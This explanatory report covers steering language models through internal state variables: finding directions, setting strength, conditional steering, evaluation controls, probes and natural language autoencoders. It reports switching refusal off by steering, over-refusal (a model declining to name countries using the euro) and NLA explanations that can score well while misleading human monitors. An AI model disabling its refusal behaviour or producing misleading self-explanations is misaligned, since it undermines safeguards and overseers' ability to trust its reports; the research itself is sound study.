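# Steering language model behaviour with internal state variables

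## What are internal state variables, and what do caution and openness mean here?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes many numbers that never appear in the text. Some of these numbers track properties of the situation or of the model's own processing, such as how likely the coming answer is to be right, whether the reply is about to be a refusal, or how much seems to be at stake. A quantity of this kind is called an *internal state variable*. Researchers read these variables from a running model. They also change them by adding to or subtracting from the numbers partway through the computation, which is called *steering*. If a model has something like a confidence level, researchers could perhaps lower it so that the model admits ignorance more often, or raise it to reduce empty hedging,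 without retraining the model.

### From tokens to directions

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes as units such as a word or a piece of a word. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the list passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP) reworks each token's list on its own. Neither part overwrites what it received. As *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, which is why people call the running total the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write it as a sum. In words:

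activation after layer ℓ = starting list for the token + everything that the attention and MLP parts of layers 1 to ℓ have added

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in its residual stream, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields about 13 million numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every entry in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token. Attention gives each token information only from itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt. Researchers usually read a state from that activation.

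Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can add a term to it, and every later layer will read that term. Choosing the term is harder. As Barez and colleagues point out, the architecture doesn't single out any individual number in the residual stream, so there is no particular reason to expect one of them to represent confidence. Researchers therefore look for a *direction*, a fixed list of numbers that has as many entries as the activation and that they take to represent a property. The value of the variable is the *projection* of the activation onto the direction. To calculate it, researchers scale the direction to length one, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up the results (a dot product).

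Suppose activations had only three numbers and the direction for confidence were (0.6, 0.8, 0). A prompt with the activation (3, 1, 2) has the value 0.6×3 + 0.8×1 + 0×2 = 2.6 along that direction, and one with (1, −2, 2) has the value 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0. The model is therefore in a more "confident" state on the first prompt. These values are meaningful only in comparison with each other. One activation also has values along many directions at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an image of the Matterhorn scores high on "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak".

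All of this depends on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. If so, projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers only some. Even the weak version is still an assumption, with evidence for and against it.

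In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for six internal variables, including perceived risk and self-assessed capability. For each variable, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that differed only in the framing around a shared question. For perceived risk, one framing described the task as safety-critical and the other described it as a practice problem with no stakes. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell which framing the model had received from its activation at the last token. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Average accuracy across the six variables was 0.63 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and close to 1.00 in one with 30 billion.

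A score like that establishes that the activations carry the difference, but not that the model uses it. One of the six variables was the expertise of the audience (explain this to a researcher, or to a five-year-old). Probes could detect it almost perfectly in the larger models' activations, yet moving the activations along that direction barely changed the replies. A probe may also simply pick up the words of the framing sentence. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the probe for computational effort was already perfect after the first layer, where little besides wording is likely to be available. An internal state variable is therefore a quantity that one can read from the activations and that may govern behaviour, though its effect on behaviour always needs a separate test.

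### Steering, training, and state kept in the prompt

Steering doesn't change the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine what each layer adds for a given input. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of a wanted behaviour, shifting the weights a little each time to make the wanted text more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and the weights shift to make the rewarded answers more probable. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way to abstain on unanswerable questions and follow up with a clarification. These changes to the weights persist for every later prompt, whereas the effect of steering ends as soon as the researcher stops adding the direction.

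A program can also keep a state for a model without touching weights or activations. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, paired a 7-billion-parameter model with three stored numbers: valence (pleasant or unpleasant), arousal and dominance. At each turn of a dialogue, a sentiment scorer based on a word list rated the exchange, a fixed rule updated the stored numbers, and the program wrote them into the next prompt in ordinary language. The rule has inertia. If a is the stored state, â the latest rating, u the current rate of change and μ a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, then

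new u = μu + (1 − μ)(â − a), and new a = a + new u.

The test was a scripted 25-turn conversation that became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14, with five runs per setting. With μ at 0 or 0.8, valence dipped and came back above zero at about turn 14 in every run. With μ at 0.95, it never came back above zero. Without stored state, it stayed near zero throughout. Much of this follows from the rule, since Subaharan plots the stored number, not a reader's judgement of the replies. The μ = 0 setting is the informative one because the rule then only copies the latest rating. Apart from a one-turn lag, any difference from the run without stored state should therefore come from what the program wrote into the prompt.

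In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) propose a more elaborate design of the same sort but report no experiments. Their program would track needs such as competence and the reduction of uncertainty, and use them to adjust settings such as how much confidence an assertion requires. It would then choose an act (answer, ask, stay silent) before any text appears. They want a state that people can inspect, and a stored state provides one. The variable certainly exists, because a programmer put it there, but it is not evidence about the network, which receives the three numbers only as more text in the prompt.

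An internal variable can change a model's behaviour even when the visible text stays the same. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports an experiment that used steering to induce a positive or negative state in a model while holding every visible token constant. The model's later choices shifted with the sign and size of the induced state. The effect passed through the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier tokens and uses to process later ones.

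### Several kinds of caution, and two kinds of openness

*Caution* covers behaviours that look alike from outside and have different grounds.

| Behaviour | Example prompt | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "Write an anonymous threat to my neighbour." | Declines, because the request is harmful |
| Abstention | "What did my grandmother eat on her wedding day?" | Has no way of knowing |
| Clarifying question | "How long is the flight?" | Asks from where to where |
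| Hedging | "Does coffee stunt children's growth?" | Probably not, with a remark on the evidence |
| Avoiding a risky action | "Clean up my desktop." (with access to the files) | Proposes a list before deleting anything |
| Openness | "Which of these two essays is better?" | Picks one and gives reasons |
| Openness to experience | "Do you agree: 'I enjoy unfamiliar music'?" | Rates itself on a personality scale |

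People most often confuse the first two rows. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, reserve "refusal" for requests that a model declines on safety grounds even though it could comply. "Abstention" is for cases where the model lacks a sufficient basis for an answer because evidence is missing, a premise is false, the problem is underspecified or it doesn't have the knowledge. They asked Llama 3.1 who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (the answer is Cleopatra). When steered along an abstention direction, the model replied that there was no record of any such person. When steered equally strongly along a refusal direction, it replied that it could not provide information on that. Gemma 3, steered along a refusal direction, objected to the question as sexually suggestive. None of these replies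 names Cleopatra, but the stated grounds are quite different. The induced "abstention" is also a false statement about history rather than an honest admission of not knowing.

Usage in the field varies. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including both expressions of uncertainty and refusals over potential harm. A narrower sense that separates the two is more useful for steering, because a direction that increases one behaviour may not increase the other, and a single count of unanswered questions would not show the difference.

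The remaining forms of caution address other risks. OpenAI's example of a misunderstood task is the desktop request, in which the assistant deletes all the files. It recommends asking clarifying questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. For errors in carrying out a task the model has understood, it recommends expressing uncertainty and controlling side effects. Refusal belongs to a third category, harmful instructions. A model could do well in one category and badly in another. For example, it might refuse every request for a threat but still delete all the files on the desktop. Caution can also lead to *over-refusal*, as when a model declines to explain how to kill a frozen process on a laptop because of the word "kill".

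*Openness* here means the tendency to answer, to commit to a view and to disclose information. Psychologists also use the word for a personality trait, a taste for new ideas, art and unfamiliar things, which this report always calls *openness to experience*. The two don't necessarily occur together, since a model might describe itself as very curious on a questionnaire but decline half of what people ask.

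### Calibration and discrimination

Whether more caution is an improvement depends on the cases in which the model becomes more cautious. For abstention, there are two standard measures of this, and both need a confidence score for each answer. The score can come from the probability the model assigns to the answer, or from a *self-report*, in which the model states how sure it is.

*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. An ECE of 0 is perfect. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen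 right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It has 60% confidence in five of its answers, and three of those are right. It has 80% confidence in the other five, and four of those are right. Confidence equals accuracy in both bins, so the ECE is zero. Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 3. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62. The model is perfectly calibrated but only a little better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

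The reverse happens too. If a model gives 99% confidence to seven right answers and 95% to three wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is about 0.28 with all ten answers in one bin.

Calibration is the easier of the two to repair from outside. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For GPT-4o on four-option factual questions the best constant was 4.1, so the raw probabilities had been far too extreme. After the correction the ECE was 0.046 and the AUROC 0.90. Gemma 3 27B came out nearly as well calibrated, at 0.049, with an AUROC of 0.81, though a later analysis in the same paper puts the figure for Gemma's confidence at 0.62. The scaling itself leaves AUROC unchanged, as Kumaran and colleagues note,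 because it preserves the order of the confidences. (Strictly this holds for two options; with four, some questions can change places.)

How well a model abstains depends on that order. If the first model above abstained whenever its confidence was below 70%, its *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, would fall from 100% to 50%. Its accuracy on the rest would rise from 70% to 80%, but it would lose three right answers to avoid two wrong ones. The second model, with a cutoff at 97%, would drop only its three wrong answers. Steering that raised confidence by the same amount on every question would increase either model's coverage, but it would not help the first model abstain on the right questions.

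## How is a direction found and set?

Most directions in the literature are differences between two average activations. A researcher collects prompts that show a property and prompts that lack it, averages the model's activations over each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) for prompts with the property and (1, 1) for prompts without it. The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length gives the unit direction (1, 0). A new prompt with the activation (1.5, 2) has the value 1.5 along that direction, which is between the group averages of 3 and 1 and closer to the average for prompts without the property.

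The arithmetic is easy. Choosing the prompts, the layer and the strength is harder, as is showing that the direction has its effect because of the intended property rather than something else.

### Choosing the prompts

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced *activation addition*, which needs only one pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the model's activations while it processed a different prompt. The steered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful".

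A single pair brings a lot of accident with it, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, whose conference version appeared in 2024, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question, followed once by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. For *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction, "yes" is the answer that shows the behaviour. The direction at a given layer is then

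average over pairs of (activation at the letter with the behaviour − activation at the letter without it).

The two halves of a pair should differ only in the property sought, because the subtraction keeps every average difference between the groups, intended or not. If the prompts with the property were also longer, and the second number tracked length, the averages in the example might be (3, 2) and (1, 1). The difference would be (2, 1), the unit direction would be about (0.89, 0.45), and any step along it would also change the length signal. The answer letters can cause the same problem. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by letter, so if the answer with the behaviour were always (A), the direction would partly represent the letter A. That answer has to be (A) in about half the pairs for the letter's effect to cancel out.

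To find a direction for refusal, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) kept the request fixed and varied only the start of the reply. It combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings, such as "Sorry, I can't" versus "Sure! Let me", which gave 10,000 pairs.

How well a direction works depends on the data used to build it. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built seven directions for refusal with the same formula and 256 examples each, changing only the dataset. They scored each direction by the share of test prompts whose response it could switch, averaged over switching refusal on and switching it off. On the model Tülu-3-8B, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. These scores are generous, since a prompt counts if any one of the tested strengths switches it. They recommend taking the examples from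 the model's own fine-tuning data, which supplied the best of the seven datasets. But an outside dataset scored 0.977, higher than the other two datasets from the fine-tuning data, so the origin of the data can't be the only thing that matters.

### Recording the activations

The activations come from one layer, and either from a single token or from an average over several. The last token of the prompt is the usual choice, though Panickssery and colleagues used the token of the answer letter. An average works better for a manner that shows over a whole reply. For example, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, averaged over every token of the response.

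Researchers can also compute candidate directions at many layers and positions before choosing one. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) computed a difference at every layer for each of the last five positions after the user's instruction, where the chat format inserts markers with little content of their own. For a model with 32 layers, this gives 160 candidates, from which they picked one using separate validation prompts.

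The last step before steering is to scale the difference to length one and check its sign. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses the sign so that values along each direction correlate positively with the presence of the concept.

### Choosing the layer

Steering is usually applied at a middle layer, because early activations mostly carry wording and a change made very late leaves the model few layers in which to use it. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 with strengths of −1 and 1. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter version, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion version. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports using layer 40 of a larger model, which left half the network to process the change.

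The best depth varies between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran the same search on seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through the network in the two Llama models and Mistral, and between 63% and 70% in Qwen2.5.

Searching for a layer can also inflate the measured effect, because the best of 32 layers will look good partly by luck. Panickssery and colleagues compared layers on the same 50 held-out questions on which they reported their effects. Raj split the questions into three sets, one for computing the direction, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for testing after all of these were fixed. The probability of the target answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the set used for choosing and 0.124 on the test set. The search therefore seems to have inflated the effects very little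 for contrastive activation addition on multiple-choice questions.

### Choosing the strength

A strength of 2 has no fixed meaning. The activation (1.5, 2) has length 2.5, so adding 2 along the direction is a change of 80%. In a layer where activations typically have length 100, the same addition would be a change of 2%. Attention and MLP parts rescale the activation to a standard size before they read it, so what reaches them is the proportion between the added vector and what was already there. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a share of the activation's own length:

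new activation = activation + share × length of activation × unit direction.

A share of 0.2 would add 0.5 to the example and give (2, 2). Lu and colleagues instead scale to the average activation length at the chosen layer, which they measured on ordinary chats. Every token then gets the same push, rather than a bigger one when its activation is longer.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out how increasing the strength changes a model's output. They analysed a simplified model with a difference-in-means direction and checked the predictions on eleven real models. The probability that a reply shows the concept mostly rises along an S-shaped curve, but most individual words become more probable at first and then less probable, until a few words dominate. At extreme strengths, the added vector outweighs the prompt, and the model produces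 much the same words whatever the user wrote. When the researchers steered models strongly towards joy, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter".

Even weak steering lowers a model's average quality on general text, measured here by cross-entropy, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to real text. At small strengths, cross-entropy rises with the square of the strength. Halving the strength therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter but the wanted effect only to about half, which favours mild steering. Scores on a particular test can still improve, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that some weak interventions improved scores for things they were not meant to affect.

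Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the text becomes visibly incoherent, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. Raj used a procedure of this kind. For each behaviour, Raj chose the strength with the greatest effect that lowered scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three tests of knowledge and reasoning, with an allowance for sampling error. Under the 1-point limit, the search often ended at a strength of zero, meaning no steering. Of the 24 remaining settings, only 9 kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new questions. Under the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 did. Raj notes that some of the failures at 1 point may reflect the cautious error allowance and not real damage.

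### Other ways of finding a direction

A probe also provides a direction. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and its weights can serve as the vector to add. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares this method with difference in means, using 50 positive and 50 negative samples for each. The two methods can give different directions. If the two numbers in the example tend to rise and fall together within each group, a good probe gives the second a negative weight to cancel the shared variation. This helps the probe separate the groups, but adding its weights to an activation would lower the second number, on which the groups don't differ. A direction that separates two groups well is therefore not always the best one to steer with.

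A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without labels, and researchers then look for features that fit their concept. One method in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) scores each feature by the gap between its average activity in two datasets, divided by the sum of its variances in them. Another keeps only the features with the largest gaps, positive or negative, and combines them into a single vector. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares features in Claude 3 Sonnet with difference vectors made from a handful of examples. Features and difference vectors both worked for two concepts, but only features worked for five others, including secrecy and sycophancy. However, the search over steering strengths was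 unsystematic, and according to the paper, difference vectors would probably do as well or better with plentiful examples. Features are most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to write prompts for.

Researchers can also train the vector itself. They freeze the model's weights and use gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network, to adjust only the added vector until the wanted text becomes probable. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that in three models, vectors trained this way were almost perpendicular to difference-in-means vectors for the same behaviour, yet had similar effects. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, never exceeded 0.04 in size. Even two difference-in-means vectors built from different examples had a cosine of 0.80 in one model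 and −0.01 in another. A direction that produces a behaviour is therefore not necessarily the only one that does.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts that the models were meant to work into their replies. At the same level of side effects, methods that learn the intervention generally had a stronger effect than those that only compute averages. On the smaller model, difference in means raised the concept score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2. A learned direction whose strength varies from token to token raised it by 1.31, and prompting the model for the concept raised it by 0.96. The learned method also reduced relevance to the user's instruction by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the prompt. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had larger side effects overall. Nearly all of the comparison used a single fixed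 layer, and the concepts came from a list of autoencoder features, so the results may not hold for states such as confidence.

Learned interventions have overtaken activation addition and contrastive activation addition as tools for control. Difference in means is still the standard starting point, partly because it needs few examples and no training. It is also useful for studying internal states because, unlike a trained vector, which only has to produce the behaviour, it measures how the activations differ when the property is present.

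### Setting the variable

Researchers can use a direction in several ways once they have found it. In the table, h is the activation, d is the unit direction, s is the strength, and h·d is the value of the activation along the direction.

| Operation | New activation | (1.5, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, s = 2 | h + s d | (3.5, 2) |
| Ablation | h − (h·d) d | (0, 2) |
| Floor at 2 | h + (2 − h·d) d if h·d is below 2; otherwise h | (2, 2) |
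| Ceiling at 2 | h − (h·d − 2) d if h·d is above 2; otherwise h | (1.5, 2) |
| Addition on condition that h·d is above 2, s = 2 | h + s d if the condition holds; otherwise h | (1.5, 2) |
| Learned steering, s = 2 | h + s M h, where M is a learned matrix | depends on M |

Addition shifts every prompt by the same amount. The example goes from 1.5 to 3.5, and a prompt already at 3 goes to 5, well past the average of the group with the property. For this reason, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that the strength alone doesn't determine how the model behaves. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, adding a refusal direction made a small Qwen model reply that it was not able to help when asked to name two countries that use the euro.

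Ablation gives every prompt the same value, zero. But zero is not the same as "without the property". In the example, the group that lacks the property averages 1, so ablation takes the activation below anything typical of either group. Siu and colleagues describe an affine variant, which removes the component along the direction and puts back the value of the reference group:

new activation = h − (h·d) d + (m·d) d + s r,

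where m is the average of the group without the property and r is the difference between the groups before scaling. With m = (1, 1) and s = 0, the example becomes (1, 2). With r = (2, 0) and s = 1, it becomes (3, 2), exactly the value of the group that has the property. Here s says where the variable should end up instead of how far to push it.

*Capping* leaves an activation alone unless it is on the wrong side of a limit. Lu and colleagues used a floor to keep models in their default assistant character, and write it as

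h − d × min(h·d − τ, 0),

where τ is the floor. For the example, h·d − τ is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the operation adds 0.5 along the direction. Replacing min with max makes it a ceiling. They chose τ from the values that turned up in 912,000 sampled replies and settled on the 25th percentile, which gave the best trade between less harm and preserved capability. A floor at one layer had little useful effect, presumably because later layers can lower the value again. They capped 8 neighbouring layers out of 64 in one model and 16 out of 80 in another.

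A floor depends on the data used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary state in some language lies lower on the axis than in English, an English floor will push up activations that were normal for that language.

### Steering only some prompts

*Conditional activation steering*, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses two directions. One represents a kind of prompt, such as hate speech, and decides whether to steer. The other represents the behaviour, such as refusal, and is what the program adds:

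new activation = h + f × s × v, where f is 1 if h matches the condition c and 0 if it doesn't.

To test for a match, Lee and colleagues project the activation onto the condition direction c, squash the projection with a smooth function, and compare its cosine with the original activation against a threshold. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold, and whether a match means being above or below that threshold. In one model, steering began when the cosine at layer 7 fell below 0.048. Once the condition holds, the program adds the behaviour direction at every later step of the reply. Both directions come from contrast pairs. Lee and colleagues centre the activations and take the first principal component, the line along which the activations vary most, instead of subtracting means.

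In seven models, the method increased refusals of harmful prompts and left refusals of harmless ones largely unchanged. The small Qwen model again answered the question about the euro, although it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

A hard threshold steers a borderline prompt that crosses it as strongly as a blatant one. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) replaces it with a strength that shrinks as the activation comes to resemble the desired group. A second factor reduces the strength, to zero if necessary, for prompts unlike anything in the contrast data. Without this factor, a strange but harmless prompt could get a strong push just because its activation points the wrong way.

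In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) use no threshold. They learn a matrix M that turns each activation h into its own steering vector, M h. M should give almost nothing for harmless prompts and the refusal direction for harmful ones. To keep the vector small for harmless prompts, they collect activations from many such prompts, find the directions in which these have no component (their *null space*), and let M respond only to the part of an activation that lies in those directions. Within this limit, they fit M by regularised least squares so that harmful activations map as closely as possible to the refusal direction.

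For example, suppose a harmless prompt has activation (1, 1), a harmful one has (3, 1), and the refusal direction is (1, 0). The harmless activation has no component along (1, −1), so M can depend only on the first number minus the second. That difference is 0 for the harmless prompt and 2 for the harmful one. Multiplying the refusal direction by half the difference gives steering vectors of (0, 0) and (1, 0), as required. But for the activation (1.5, 2), the steering vector is (−0.25, 0), and a strength of 2 moves the activation to (1, 2), slightly away from refusal. The null-space constraint protects harmless prompts that resemble the ones collected, but not necessarily activations that resemble neither group.

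### Judging the outputs

A changed answer is weak evidence by itself that a direction represents the intended property, because any large enough disturbance changes answers. The simplest check is to run the same procedure with the strength set to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses such a run to measure any difference caused by the software rather than the direction. The usual next step is to add random directions of the same length. If they change the behaviour as much as the chosen direction does, the change is not due to the property.

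Random directions are a weak comparison, though. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one under study, and two vectors of equal length can disturb the output to very different degrees. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore matched directions by how much each changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. They tested a direction against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It moved their score by 4.23, more than any of 320 random directions did, but about one random direction in twenty moved the score by 2.35 or more, over half as much. Raj also ran matched controls and found average effects near zero, but positive and negative effects cancel out in an average, so the real direction's effect needs to be compared with the spread of the random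 effects.

A harder test is to swap the labels "with" and "without" in a random half or so of the contrast pairs and compute the direction again. This keeps the prompts and the procedure the same but should remove the direction's meaning. Four of Luo and colleagues' 320 shuffled directions beat the real one, enough to fail the threshold they had set in advance. All four were close copies of the real direction, with cosines above 0.80. The two-number example shows how this can happen. If every pair differs by (2, 0), swapping some pairs and averaging still gives a multiple of (1, 0), and scaling to length one restores either the original direction or its opposite. A study that uses this control should therefore report how similar the shuffled directions are to the real one. It also needs enough shuffled directions. Luo and colleagues calculated that, with three kinds of control and a threshold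 of 0.01, 100 draws of each could never produce a significant result and they needed at least 299.

The final test should use prompts that were not used to compute the direction or choose its settings, and at least some should have a different form. Raj took the settings that had passed the 3-point budget on multiple-choice questions and tested them on free-form writing. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 4 without knowing which were steered. Steering changed sycophancy as intended, with scores of 1.35 when the direction was subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when it was added. But adding the refusal direction did not increase refusal in free text, and hallucination rose slightly whether its direction was added or subtracted.

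Free text also shows damage that a choice between two letters can't. Panickssery and colleagues limited their steering strengths because larger ones visibly spoiled the writing. In Raj's test, 12 of 288 sets of replies included one that did not finish within 4,096 tokens. The same settings lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not among the protected tests, by about 10 points on average, though with only 64 problems the drop was clear in 14 of 56 cases. Such checks matter especially for caution, because a model that has lost the ability to answer may seem careful if only unanswered questions are counted.

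## How well can an internal state be read, by instruments or by asking the model?

Researchers need a way to read a model's internal state to tell whether steering changed its confidence, or whether it was already wary before steering. They can train a probe on the activations, translate the activations into English, or ask the model, but these methods don't always give the same result.

### Probes

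A common kind of probe, the logistic regression, adds a constant b to its weighted sum of the numbers in the activation h (w stands for the weights) and squashes the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

In the earlier two-number example, activations averaged (3, 1) with the property and (1, 1) without it. A probe with weights (2, 0) and constant −4 puts the boundary halfway between these averages, where the first number is 2. For the activation (1.5, 2), the total is 3 − 4 = −1, so the probe estimates a probability of 0.27 that the property is present. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a set of labelled activations, and researchers then measure accuracy on activations left out of training.

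High accuracy on a balanced test can mislead when the state is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of the replies in which a state is present and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half the test replies show the state, the probe's accuracy is 95%. If only 10 replies in 1,000 show it, the probe will flag nine or ten of them along with about 50 others, so roughly five flags in six will be wrong.

What a probe measures also depends on its training examples. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models. They had each model answer neutral questions under two opposing instructions, such as to act happy and to act sad, and compared the average activations. When they steered a model along a probe's direction, an outside judge picked the reply steered towards the named state 63% to 97% of the time, against 50% for guessing.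 They also told each model to express a state strongly, such as by replying as happily as possible, and deleted that instruction before taking the reading. The probe's score still rose in all 32 combinations of model and state, clearly so in 31. However, they accept that their probes may read the mood a text expresses and not a separate state of the model.

A signal can also be readable without affecting the reply, as with the expertise of the audience in the first section. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the later half of the network, the activations moved towards the direction for that word. In Claude Opus 4.1, they returned to their usual level by the final layer, so the word did not affect the output. A probe two-thirds of the way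 through the network would have detected "aquariums" while the model was writing about something else.

### Translating activations into text

A probe can only detect what someone trained it to detect. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in English without being told what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds an NLA from two copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's usual list of numbers, and writes four or five short snippets. The *reconstructor* receives only those snippets and tries to reproduce the original activation.

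The two train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce the squared distance between its output and the true activation. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the smaller that distance is. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than the mean, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

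This reward does not require the verbaliser's text to be true, or even to be English. In early runs the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a model reading a given text would be attending to. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from the style of those summaries.

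To check the explanations for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the text, shuffled its parts and translated it into French, and the score fell only a little. They also used the explanations to steer. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned both versions of the explanation back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time. An early version of the model had also answered an English message in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, and this led the team to faulty training data where someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. When the researchers rewrote tests to be more realistic, readings of the model's unspoken suspicion of being tested fell or stayed the same,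 as expected.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are much less reliable about details than about themes. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the Opus 4.6 NLA was right in 64% of its claims about a text's theme, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. But they could only check claims about the text. People want NLAs for claims about what the model is "thinking", which can't be checked against the text.

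Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the verbaliser's text is accurate. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "calm" wherever it should have written "afraid", and vice versa, and the reconstructor had learned to swap the words back. The score would be the same, but every human reader would be misled. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes something close to this in practice. Its NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started from deliberately false summaries and ended with a score of 0.68, against 0.70 for one trained normally, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normally trained NLA also did poorly, as its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. However, this was a small model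 with little training data, and the Opus figures are far better.

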